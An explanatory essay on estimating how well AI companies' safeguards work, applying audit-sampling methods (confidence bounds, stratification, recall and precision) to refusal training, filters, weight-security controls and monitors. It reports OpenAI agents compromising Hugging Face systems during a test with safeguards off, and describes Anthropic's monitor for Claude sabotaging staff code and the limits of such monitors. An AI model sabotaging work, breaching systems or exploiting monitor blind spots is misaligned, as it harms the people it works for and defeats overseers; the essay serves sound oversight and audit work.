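# Estimating how well AI companies' safeguards work from samples, internal audits and outside audits

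## What it means for a safeguard to work, and who checks

AI companies use the word *safeguard* for any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from a system they have put into use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each run several at once, because a model that helps a biologist or a network engineer can also help someone who wants to poison or rob people. Neither company can check every case where a safeguard should have worked, so someone tests a sample, perhaps a few hundred conversations or thirty of the company's security procedures, and draws a conclusion about the whole. Financial auditors have long worked this way, and much of the vocabulary for judging AI safeguards comes from them.

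### The kinds of safeguard

Companies build some of the protection into the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests, such as a request for a program to break into a hospital's network. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safety rules.) OpenAI chose the test set, and real attackers do not send requests in the same proportions, so 91.5% is not the share of harmful requests that Astra refuses in daily use.

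A real-time filter, also called a classifier, is a separate program that checks the user's message and the model's answer during the exchange and cuts it off if it detects something forbidden. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes filters that are themselves language models and that at first checked only for help with biological weapons. If someone asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the filter stops the answer. Every filter raises false alarms, so it occasionally blocks an innocent microbiologist too.

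Offline monitors scan stored conversations. No user is waiting for the result, so a company can give them more computing time to make them more accurate, but they run too late to stop the conversations they flag. An offline monitor might detect that one account has split a dangerous question into forty harmless-looking ones, and staff can then close the account.

Access controls determine who may use what. Anthropic lets organisations skip some of its filters after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules, so a vaccine laboratory, for example, could do work that the filters would otherwise block. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must present a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The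 company also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, reasoning that a thief would then need a long time to take such large files.

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep dangerous users away from it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures working as attacks change. The scheme leaves out theft of the model's weights, which is sensible for people who test misuse but risky for anyone who wants to judge a company as a whole.

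Auditors prefer to work with a smaller unit than the safeguard, called a *control*. This is one specific procedure that a person can check, such as requiring a second approval for access to the model weights. Anthropic counted more than 100 new controls in its 2025 security upgrade.

### Three questions inside the word "effective"

An auditor can ask three questions about the two-person rule for the weights. The first is whether the rule, if everybody followed it, would stop one dishonest employee from copying the model, which is a question about *design effectiveness*. The second is whether people did follow it on every request from January to December, which is a question about *operating effectiveness*. The third is whether the rule made theft less likely, and answering yes to the first two does not settle it.

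The two technical terms come from accounting. *AS 2201* is a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Under this standard, a control passes on design if it can prevent or catch serious errors or fraud when competent people with the proper authority carry it out as written. It passes on operation if it runs as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence. So if the second approval for the weights always comes from a junior colleague who has no power to refuse, the control fails even though the log lists two names for each request.

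The PCAOB also ranks the ways an auditor can test whether a control works. Asking staff gives the weakest evidence, and an auditor may never rely on it alone. Watching staff work gives stronger evidence, reading the records gives stronger evidence still, and performing the control oneself gives the strongest. To test the two-person rule this last way, an auditor might try to open the weights with only one key.

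Whether a control is well designed depends on which attackers it is meant to stop. The AI Security Institute therefore has companies begin by writing down what each safeguard must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they assume. Anthropic's 2025 protections for its model weights were meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders. An auditor's approval of the design of those controls therefore does not cover an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

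Security engineers include outcomes in the definition of a working safeguard. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a *security control assessment* covers whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". But the desired outcome here is that the system meets its security requirements, which does not by itself show that the controls reduce harm in the world.

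A safeguard can be well designed and run as intended, yet still fail to prevent the harm it was built for. Suppose a company's biological-weapons filter blocks 99 of 100 test requests, and logs prove that it ran on every conversation all year. In June, thieves copy the model's weights from a badly protected server and run the model on their own machines without the filter. The filter passes on design and on operation, but it does not restrict the thieves at all. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that controls on a model's behaviour do not protect its weights from theft, and Anthropic gives the same reason for guarding its weights.

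The opposite case happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI had its production safeguards switched off as part of the testing procedure, so they were not operating. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the safeguards' design, made by the company that owns the design.

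### From the part to the whole

Here is a made-up example that uses the remaining terms. A town library takes back 1,000 books in March, and whoever is at the desk is supposed to check each book for damage and initial a slip. The head librarian wants to know how often staff skip the check. Her *population*, everything she wants a conclusion about, is the 1,000 returns. Her *sampling frame*, the set she can draw from, is a box of only 900 slips, because 100 books came through the night letterbox and nobody wrote slips for them. She shuffles the slips, takes out 50 as her *sample* and finds three without initials. Each of the three is a *deviation*, a tested item in which the control failed or nobody applied it. Three in 50 is 6%, and 6% of 900 is 54, so she estimates that staff skipped the check on about 54 of the books that have slips. This step from the sample to the larger set is called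 *projection*. The sample could have contained unusually few deviations by chance, and auditors allow for this with a margin called a confidence bound.

She still knows nothing about the night returns. If staff checked all 100, the rate for the month is about 54 in 1,000. If they checked none, it is 154 in 1,000. Sampling more slips from the same box will not narrow that range. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, likewise warns that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, so they must sample from a source that includes them. For the librarian, that source might be the computer's list of returned books.

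The librarian also has to decide what counts as a deviation. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), the Australian version of the international standard, requires a clear understanding of this. Under the standard, if coffee has made a slip unreadable and she can't test that return any other way, she must count it as a deviation, even though the book may be undamaged. PCAOB similarly notes that a payment without a recorded approval may have been proper, and that real errors normally occur at a lower rate than deviations.

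When a figure about an AI safeguard looks impressive, it is usually the sampling frame, the set of cases the sample was drawn from, that needs a second look. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its programming tool, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The sample is enormous, but the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff. A hospital or bank that rents the model wants to know how it behaves with outside customers, who may ask for quite different things, and a larger sample of internal tasks would not show that.

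### Why nobody tests everything

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a rare figure for volume. From May 2025 until April 2026, about 50,000 people with access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where the blocking filters did not run, generated around 133 million exchanges. A reviewer reading one exchange a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need more than 1,200 years to read these exchanges, which do not include any from the public product.

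A minute each is also optimistic, because it takes a specialist to judge whether an answer about virology would help a weapon-maker. Anthropic had to get advice on how such weapons projects succeed or fail from outside organisations, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. PCAOB justifies sampling by having the auditor weigh the cost and time of examining everything against the damage that a wrong conclusion would do. If the damage would be bad enough, the auditor examines everything. That may be feasible for the year's requests to open the weights, but not for the year's conversations.

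Machines can read far more than people can. OpenAI runs a monitor over all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and says this takes significant compute. The monitor is itself a safeguard, so someone still has to find out how often it is wrong. Models can do part of this checking too. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes using the company's own models to grade Claude's answers in safety tests, with people checking the grades. People still have to review some cases themselves, and they can review only a few.

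Privacy also restricts what an auditor can see. Anthropic monitors stored conversations only within its limits on retention and privacy, and an auditor cannot sample a conversation that the company has deleted or promised not to read. She cannot assume that the missing conversations resemble the ones she can see.

### Who produces the estimate

Most published figures come from the people who run the safeguard, or at least from the company that employs them. OpenAI's 91.5% is one such figure. On a larger scale, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report evaluates how far the company's own systems pose a catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's own monitoring and weight security are part of the evidence. These teams know the systems better than anyone else will, but they are also assessing their own work.

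A second team inside the company, such as a risk or compliance team, can review the first team's conclusions. Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team reviewed the company's *2025 pilot risk report* and saw the passages that the company withheld from the public. Such a team has no safeguard of its own to defend, but it may well answer to the same executives as the people it reviews.

Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as a function that gives independent assurance (confidence justified by evidence) about how an organisation governs itself and manages risk, and that reports directly to the board. Listed companies and banks have had internal audit for decades. At the leading AI companies, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone yet gives assurance this broad; existing checks mostly concern particular model abilities or security certificates.

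Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide outside auditors' work into verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as that two people approved every access to the weights last year. Evaluation means measuring or analysing something directly, such as how much a filter catches. They also note that the company has access but a conflict of interest, while outsiders may be free of the conflict but often lack the access. Companies can choose to narrow this gap. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the same pilot report as the Stress-Testing Team and also saw the withheld text. Since April 2026, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its managers, may request an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers the company picks need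 the Trust's approval.

### The chain from population to rating

The estimate takes the same five steps whoever does the work, and a mistake in an early step carries through to the result. A rule at OpenAI can serve as an example. When the monitoring of OpenAI's training and testing runs detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether staff followed this rule for a year. The figures are again invented.

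1. Define the population. She takes all 1,200 such alarms of the year. Breaches that the monitor never noticed are outside that set, so her result will describe how people respond to alarms and will be silent about what the monitor misses.
2. Draw the sample. She picks 60 alarms at random from the paging log. If the log lost a week in March, no alarm from that week can turn up.
3. Grade it. For each alarm she decides whether the teams cleared it or paused the run in time. One team cleared an alarm after 28 minutes and was wrong to do so. Its members followed the rule, so in a test of operation this is a pass, and in a test of outcome it is a failure. She needs to have chosen between the two before she started.
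4. Project it. In three of the 60 cases the teams neither cleared the alarm nor paused the run in time. That is 5%, and 5% of 1,200 is 60 alarms. The estimate holds for the year she sampled, with that year's staff and that year's models.
5. Rate the result. Somebody now has to turn 5% into a word. PCAOB suggests that an accountant who leans heavily on one control might tolerate a deviation rate of 5% or less, and one with other evidence to hand 10% or more, but those numbers are for invoices, where a missed approval seldom costs much. The word tends to travel further than the number. The Next Web reports that Anthropic moved its own rating of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and a reader who has only those two words cannot tell how large the change was.

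## Testing some controls and projecting to all of them

In the made-up example of the paging alarms, three failures in a random sample of 60 gave an estimated failure rate of 5% for the year. Another random sample of 60 might have contained one failure, or six. Given that variation, the auditor cannot rule out a true rate of about 12%, which would mean more than 140 mishandled alarms instead of the estimated 60. Auditors work out such limits by *attribute sampling*, in which they count how many sampled items have a particular attribute, such as a second approval, and how many lack it.

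The rules for testing some controls and projecting the results to all of them come mainly from the PCAOB's AS 2315 and International Standard on Auditing 530. Many countries publish their own editions of the latter, such as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). The two standards agree on nearly everything relevant here.

### Planning the sample

Auditors check a control's design before sampling, because there is no point in measuring how often staff follow a rule that wouldn't work anyway. GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which auditors of US federal agencies use, has them test the operation of controls that are already suitably designed and in place.

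She then picks three numbers. The *tolerable deviation rate* is the highest failure rate at which she would still rely on the control. The *expected rate* is her guess at the actual rate, perhaps based on last year's results or a quick look at a few items. The third is the confidence level. PCAOB expresses this as the risk of trusting a control too much and mentions 5% to 10% as typical, which corresponds to 95% to 90% confidence. A sample can also make a sound control look bad. IAASA is mainly concerned about too much trust, because it can lead to a wrong opinion, while too little trust usually just means extra work.

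Suppose the auditor tolerates a 5% deviation rate, expects no deviations and wants 95% confidence. If staff really skipped the control 5% of the time, each randomly drawn item would have a 0.95 chance of being clean, and n items would all be clean with a probability of 0.95^n. She needs a sample large enough to make that probability at most 5%. It is 5.1% at 58 items and 4.8% at 59, so she needs 59. If she tolerated 10%, she would need only 29, and if she tolerated 1%, she would need 299.

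The expected rate matters because a plan that allows no deviations often leads to rejecting good controls. Suppose the true rate is 1%, well within her tolerance. A sample of 59 still has a 45% chance of containing at least one deviation, which would lead her to reject a control she should accept. If she instead tests 93 items and allows one deviation, the chance of wrongly rejecting that control drops to 24%, while a control that fails 5% of the time still has less than a 5% chance of being accepted.

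She should settle all this before she sees any results. IAASA lets an auditor extend a sample after a disappointing result, which is sensible but makes her more likely to accept a bad control. Suppose she accepts a control if 59 items show no deviations, or if they show one and 34 more show none. The second option raises her chance of accepting a control that fails 5% of the time to 7.5%.

Next she needs a complete list to draw from. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) describe a version of this step for AI developers. The auditor obtains an inventory of every model the company built or changed during the period and checks it against the training logs and deployment systems before selecting models to examine.

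A random number generator is the cleanest way to select items. Taking every 50th item from a random starting point also works, unless the list has a repeating pattern. If each shift produces exactly 50 log entries, every 50th entry comes from the same point in a shift. IAASA does not accept haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system, for statistical sampling. It also warns against taking a block, such as all requests from one week in May, because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other. A bigger sample does not solve either problem. Statistical sampling requires the auditor to select items at random and use probability theory to evaluate the result. FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British edition, points out that sample size does not distinguish it from other kinds of sampling.

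Some controls may leave no records to sample. PCAOB gives the example of controls that depend mainly on separating people's duties. If a company forbids the engineer who writes a filter from approving its release, the auditor checks who holds which permission. For other controls, the auditor may be able to test every item instead of a sample. *AS 1105*, PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, allows for this where she can automate the test. A script could compare every entry in a year's access log with the list of approvals, which would remove the uncertainty from sampling. But the script might have a bug, and it would check only what is in the log.

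### What a clean sample rules out

A hypothetical company has 100 security controls. An auditor tests 25 of them, chosen at random, and all 25 pass. Her best estimate is that none of the 100 controls are failing, but that estimate isn't enough on its own, because she hasn't tested the other 75.

To find out how many failures there could be among them, she assumes a number and works out how likely her clean result would have been. If exactly one control were failing, the chance of missing it would have been 75/100, or 75%. If two were failing, the chance of missing both would have been 75/100 × 74/99, or about 56%. Each further failing control adds another fraction to the product. With nine failing controls, the chance of a clean sample is 6.6%, and with ten it is 4.8%. So at 95% confidence she can rule out ten or more failing controls, but not nine.

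This is the *hypergeometric* calculation, the right one when the auditor draws from a small, fixed population without putting items back. For a population of N controls of which K are failing, the chance that a sample of n contains no failures is

C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The upper bound is the largest K for which this chance is still above 0.05.

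With a very large population, removing 25 items hardly changes what is left, and a simpler formula works. If a share p of all items is failing, a sample of n is clean with a probability of (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the *zero-failure bound*:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 25 this formula, called the binomial, gives 11.3%. That is higher than the nine in 100 from the exact count because the binomial formula doesn't account for the auditor having already cleared a quarter of the population. Nine is the better answer if she wants to know about these 100 controls. The 11.3% is suitable if she treats the 100 as examples of what this company's engineers produce and wants to draw conclusions about the controls they will build next year, provided they keep working the same way.

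For mental arithmetic, the bound is roughly 3/n, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation simplifies to np ≈ 3.

| Items tested, all clean | Zero-failure bound at 95% | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

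A larger population usually doesn't need a much larger sample. If a sample of 25 has no failures, the upper bound on failures is four in a population of 50 (8%), nine in 100 (9%) and 111 in 1,000 (11.1%), and the percentage barely changes for larger populations. IAASA describes the effect of population size on sample size as negligible for large populations. An auditor can therefore learn about as much from 60 random requests out of a million as from 60 out of ten thousand.

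Ruling out every failure is much harder. The auditor needs 39 clean tests to say with 95% confidence that at most five of the 100 controls are failing, and 95 to say that none is. Sampling can therefore exclude widespread failure with relatively few tests, but it is poorly suited to excluding a single failure, which matters a great deal if the failing control is the one protecting the model's weights.

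The 95% means that if ten or more controls were failing, a clean sample like hers would turn up less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that fewer than ten are failing. Someone with good reason to expect trouble, for example because half the security team had quit, could look at the same 25 passes and reasonably stay more worried than someone who knew nothing about the company.

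### When some of the sample fails

Now suppose that the auditor tests 40 controls and three fail. Her estimate for all the controls is simply the sample's own rate, 7.5%.

The upper bound takes more work. The auditor looks for the failure rate p at which a result as good as hers, meaning three failures or fewer, would happen only 5% of the time. With x failures in n items, she solves

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to x

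The answer is the one-sided exact binomial bound, also called the *Clopper-Pearson* bound. When x is above zero, the formula has no neat solution, so she uses a computer to try values of p. At p = 18.3%, the chance of no failures in 40 is 0.03%, of one failure 0.3%, of two 1.2% and of three 3.5%, which add up to 5%. The bound is therefore about 18%, well over twice the estimate. When x is zero, only the first term remains, and the formula reduces to the zero-failure bound.

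If those 40 came from a fixed set of 100 controls, the hypergeometric version again gives a tighter bound of at most 15 failing controls, made up of the three she found and up to 12 of the 60 she did not test. Much software prints a two-sided 95% interval instead, which leaves 2.5% at each end. For three failures in 40, that interval runs from 1.6% to 20.4%, so a reader comparing two companies should check that both used the same kind of bound.

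In a PCAOB example with a tolerable rate of 5%, no deviations in a sample of 60 may be good enough, while two or more may be too many. The first part is consistent with the zero-failure bound, which is 4.9% for a sample of 60. The example doesn't cover exactly one deviation. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain at most one deviation about 19% of the time, well above the 5% to 10% risk that the same standard mentions. An auditor applying that risk range would not accept one deviation either.

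A company may argue that one of the three failures in 40 was a fluke. IAASA allows an auditor to treat a failure as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and she must do extra work to establish with a high degree of certainty that it does not represent the rest. The temptation to agree with the company is strong, because dropping one failure would cut the estimate from 7.5% to 5% and the bound from about 18% to about 15%. The reason for a failure still matters. If all three come from one office, she may decide to test every control there. She also learns more from an employee deliberately getting around a control than from three cases of forgetfulness.

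### What a pass means when a control runs all year

So far we have treated each control as either passing or failing. But some controls, such as the second approval for access to the weights, are used many times, and the accounting standards are mostly written for these repeated uses. The auditor samples access requests, checks whether each got the second approval, and then passes or fails the control. If she does this for a sample of 25 controls out of 100, her estimate for all 100 is uncertain both because she tested only some of the controls and because she checked only some uses of each.

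Suppose she passes a control if 25 randomly chosen uses are all clean. A control that staff skip 5% of the time will pass this test 28% of the time. So the earlier bound of nine in 100 covers only controls that would fail her test, and the number that staff sometimes skip could be much higher. To narrow this gap, she has to test more uses of each control rather than more controls.

Security auditors face this issue in *SOC 2* (System and Organization Controls 2) reports, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls over security or related matters such as privacy. In a Type 2 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed and whether they operated effectively throughout a stated period. The report can also describe the accountant's tests and their results, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Linford & Co, which carries out these audits,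 says the main sampling decisions are the selection method, the sample size and the tolerable deviation rate. Financial auditors use the same approach.

The stated period varies a lot. minware's *SOC 2 Type II Report* (2025) covers the twelve months to September 2025. QuesTek Innovations' *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025) covers only three months, from 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024. A customer who asks only whether a supplier has a Type 2 report would not notice the difference. A quarterly review of authorised users would happen about once in three months and four times in a year. With so few reviews, the auditor should test them all, but even then one good review is little evidence that staff do them consistently.

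The PCAOB recommends that the auditor select items in a way that could include any part of the period. If she draws all her requests from January to June, she learns nothing about December, when the person who usually gives the second approval may be on holiday. A Type 2 opinion covers only the past period stated on the report's cover, and a company that replaces half its controls the next week can still show customers the same report.

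### Random draws, chosen items and strata

All the formulas above require the auditor to draw her sample at random. She can calculate how likely a clean result would have been only because she knows how likely each possible sample was. If she picks the controls by her own judgment, she doesn't know those probabilities and can't justify the 95% figure, however experienced or honest she is.

Auditors often call a sample "representative". According to AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2017), a guide from the American accountants' institute, they usually mean that the results should correspond, at the stated level of risk, to what the auditor would have found by examining every item in the same way. An auditor can't state that level of risk for a set of controls that merely looks like a fair mix.

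Picking controls by judgement is still often the best way to find problems. In another invented example, ten of a company's 100 controls are failing, and eight of those ten are among the 20 newest. An auditor who suspects new controls tests those 20 and finds the eight failures. If she projected that rate to all 100 controls, she would report 40 failures, four times the real number. But a random sample of 20 would have found only two failures on average. The company can fix the eight she found right away, which is probably more useful to it than a good estimate.

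The error can just as easily go the other way. If the company chooses which controls the auditor sees, it may offer the ones with tidy paperwork, and 20 passes out of 20 would then be weak evidence about the other 80. PCAOB says that an auditor who selects items because they are suspicious, important or error-prone is not sampling and may not project the results to the whole population. She can still report what she found in the items she tested.

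*Stratified sampling* lets her do both. She divides the population into groups, or strata, and treats each one separately. Suppose she marks ten of the 100 controls as critical and tests all ten, then tests 30 of the other 90, chosen at random. Three of the critical controls fail, and so does one of the 30. She shouldn't pool these results, because she tested every critical control but only a third of the others. Pooling would give four failures in 40 tests, or 10%, and lead her to report, wrongly, that ten of the 100 controls fail.

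IAASA has auditors project results only within the stratum they came from and then combine the projections. The auditor tested all 10 critical controls, so the three failures there need no projection. She found one failure in a sample of 30 ordinary controls, which projects to three in all 90. Her estimate is therefore six failing controls in 100. The 95% upper bound for the ordinary stratum is 11 of 90, so she can be 95% confident that at most 14 of the 100 are failing. Because she tested every critical control, she also knows which of them are failing.

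She has to define the strata before she sees the results. If she moved a control into the critical group because it had failed, the tested controls left in the ordinary group would no longer be a random sample, and her estimate of failures in that group would be too low.

### Why 99 passes out of 100 can still be bad

A pass rate counts every control equally, but some controls matter more than others. For example, two companies might each have 100 controls, one of which guards against half of the total risk, measured as expected harm, while the other 99 share the remaining half equally. If only that main control is broken at the first company, the company passes 99% of its controls but removes only half of the risk. If the main control works at the second company but ten of the smaller ones are broken, the company passes only 90% but removes about 95% of the risk. Ranking the two by pass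 rate would put the first company ahead, even though the second has removed more risk.

Random sampling makes this worse because it can easily miss the control that matters. A sample of 25 controls from the first company has a 75% chance of leaving out the broken one and finding no failures. The auditor would then correctly report that at most nine of the 100 controls are failing, but the company would still be open to half the harm.

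The shares of risk in this example are invented, and real ones are very hard to get. Nobody has good figures for how much a second approval or a limit on outgoing data reduces the risk of weight theft. Controls also overlap, so their contributions don't simply add up. But an auditor can see that some controls deserve a complete test without knowing exact shares, and she only needs to sort them roughly to define a critical stratum.

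Some controls work only in combination, and their separate pass rates overstate how well they work together. Anthropic's rule for the weights involves a physical key and a second approval. If the key check fails on 4% of requests and the approval is missing on a different 4%, an auditor with a 5% tolerance would pass both controls, although 8% of requests went through without the full procedure. The PCAOB tells auditors to treat controls that are needed together as a single procedure and count deviations on that basis.

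Even a complete and well-weighted test of controls can leave out the most important number, which for a filter is its recall, the share of harmful requests it catches. A record that a company ran its filter on every conversation shows that the control operated, but recall must be measured separately on harmful requests.

### Anthropic's 2025 security controls

The best-documented public example is Anthropic's May 2025 account of its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which included more than 100 new security controls. Besides adopting the two-person rule and limiting outgoing data, the company blocked unapproved software on staff computers and required extra review of some changes to the code that protects the weights. It planned for 5% to 10% of employees to work on security and reported that 5.2% did.

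Anthropic also lists SOC 2 Type 2, CSA STAR Level 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 among its attestations and certifications, and all four required audits. Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of the new controls and suggested improvements, and hired attackers test the company's defences. This is more evidence than a company provides by declaring itself secure. It suggests that Anthropic has a working system for managing security and lets outsiders criticise it.

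But readers can't tell from any of it how many of the new controls work. Anthropic does not say how many controls anyone tested, how the testers chose them, how many passed or what period the tests covered. It also does not say which of the new controls the four audits covered. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to confirm that such audits cover a developer's training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems. A SOC 2 Type 2 audit could have tested the new controls only for the months in which they existed, and Anthropic gives no dates.

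The SOC 2 report may answer some of these questions. But such reports are meant for the company's management, customers, business partners and other specified parties, according to an appendix to Blanco and Best's written statement (2022) on cybersecurity in health benefit plans (hosted on the US Department of Labor's website). The public learns little more than that a report exists.

In the most candid part, a short list of plans, Anthropic said it intended to resolve and reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, track more visibly whether staff resolve exceptions on time, and automate more of its compliance checks. So exceptions existed in May 2025, but Anthropic does not say how many there were or whether any involved the weights. I don't read this admission as a bad sign in itself, because it would be hard to believe that a large organisation with 100 new controls had no exceptions.

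Exceptions also complicate the counting. Suppose staff open the weights 1,000 times in a year and managers excuse 40 of those from the second approval. If the rule allows such exceptions, an auditor could find no deviations even though 4% of the openings had no second approval. She should report both figures. Bypasses are harder to count, because someone who goes around the approval system may leave no entry in the log the auditor samples from.

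A history without incidents would not fill these gaps. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), citing an earlier PCAOB standard, notes that an auditor has to test a control directly and cannot infer that it works from finding no errors in the accounts. Similarly, a company whose model weights have never been stolen may have good controls, or capable attackers may not yet have tried to steal them.

Anthropic could give readers much of what they need, without revealing anything useful to an attacker, by publishing the number of controls, the number tested, how the auditor chose which to test, the number of deviations and the dates, with critical controls listed separately. If it reported "25 of 100 tested, drawn at random, no deviations, January to June", readers could work out that up to nine controls might still be failing.

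## Measuring how much harmful use a filter or monitor catches

To measure a filter's recall, the share of harmful conversations it catches, somebody has to read conversations and decide which ones were harmful. That is easy enough for the conversations the filter stopped. The harmful ones it missed are unlabeled in the company's records, among a far larger number of harmless ones.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

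Suppose a monitor scans 100,000 stored conversations in a month and, for now, that someone knows which of them involve harmful use.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 99,180 | 99,200 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The monitor flagged 80 of the 100 harmful conversations, so its recall is 80%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is 10% (80 of 800). Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless conversations that it flagged, is 0.7% (720 of 99,900).

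A monitor with a low false positive rate can still have low precision, though people easily confuse the two. This monitor flags only 0.7% of harmless conversations, but nine out of ten of its flags are false alarms because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If harmful use fell to ten conversations a month and the monitor stayed the same, its precision would drop to about 1%. So we can learn little about precision on one company's traffic from a figure measured on another's. Recall depends on what kind of harm people attempt, but not on how common harm is.

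A company can always raise recall by flagging more, and a monitor that flags everything has 100% recall but is useless. A recall figure therefore means little without the false positive rate. Similarly, a model that refused every question about suicide would do well on a test of refusals but would not help the people asking. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

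### Reading what the monitor did not flag

Staff normally read flagged conversations because harmful use is concentrated there. An auditor who reads all 800 flagged conversations and finds 80 harmful ones knows that the monitor's precision is 10%, but she can't calculate its recall without knowing how many harmful conversations it missed. Recall would be 80% if it missed 20 and 10% if it missed 720, and the 800 conversations she read would be the same in either case.

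She has to read some of the other 99,200. Suppose she picks one in 20 at random (4,960 conversations) and finds one that is harmful. Each had a one in 20 chance of being picked, so the one she found stands for 20. She estimates 20 misses and a recall of 80/(80 + 20), or 80%. If she forgot to weight that conversation, she would count 81 harmful conversations, 80 of them flagged, and report a recall of 99%.

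The general rule is to give each harmful item a weight of 1/π, where π is the chance that the auditor had of selecting it:

estimated recall = (sum of weights of flagged harmful items) / (sum of weights of all harmful items found)

The auditor has read nearly 5,000 unflagged conversations and found one harmful one, which is weak evidence of how many were missed. By the same reasoning as for failing controls, she can't rule out 92 misses at 95% confidence, so the recall could be as low as 47%.

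Many monitors give each conversation a score and flag those above a threshold. The auditor could use these scores to cut her reading by about half, by reading half of the 1,200 conversations just below the threshold and one in 50 of the remaining 98,000. Suppose she finds nine harmful conversations in the first group, which implies 18 in the whole group, and none in the second. Her best estimate of recall is then 82%, but the second group could still contain 148 harmful conversations that received low scores. This plan finds more missed conversations per hour of reading, but most of them scored just below the threshold. It gives her less information about harmful conversations with much lower scores.

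When OpenAI monitors its own models, it also checks a sample of the activity that was not flagged. According to a Spanish-language news article, Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company first applies activation probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal numbers for worrying patterns. A second model then reviews whatever the probes flag. OpenAI is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the second model a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag. Each real problem found in that sample represents an estimated 20 in all the unflagged traffic. However, if the second model misses the same kinds of problems as the probes, this method will underestimate how many the probes miss.

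### Anthropic's monitor for its own coding agents

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for one monitor. The monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.5, checks whether Claude tries to sabotage the work of Anthropic staff when they use Claude Code, a tool with which Claude edits programs and runs commands. For more than 90% of employees, it runs on at least 10% of code edits and commands. Each check also covers earlier actions in the same session, so total coverage is more than 10% of actions. A fairly small minority of staff opted out, some because they handle user data that needs more privacy protection than the monitor can yet offer.

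The supervisor raises about 10,000 flags a week. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, discards common kinds of false alarm, and a tool based on the same model summarises the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Neither the supervisor nor employees found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage that worry Anthropic.

If the researcher drew the 20 transcripts at random from all 10,000 flags and found nothing wrong, up to 14% of that week's flags, or about 1,400, could still be real alarms. The summaries add evidence, but they cover only the flags that the Sonnet filter passes, and Anthropic did not include the filter in its tests. If the filter discarded one in five real alarms, a supervisor with 91% recall would have an effective recall of 73%.

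Anthropic tested the supervisor itself, in what it calls an early pilot evaluation, on four sets of sessions that contained sabotage. The right-hand column adds the lowest recall that each result supports at 95% confidence. We calculated it with the exact binomial method for failing controls, counting misses instead of failures.

| Test set | Sessions | Recall | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sessions with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% | 87% |
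| Sessions from the UK's AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% | 92% |
| Sessions from trainee researchers with Apollo Research, which tests AI models | 46 | 98% | 90% |
| Real sessions, edited by hand | 5 | 100% | 55% |

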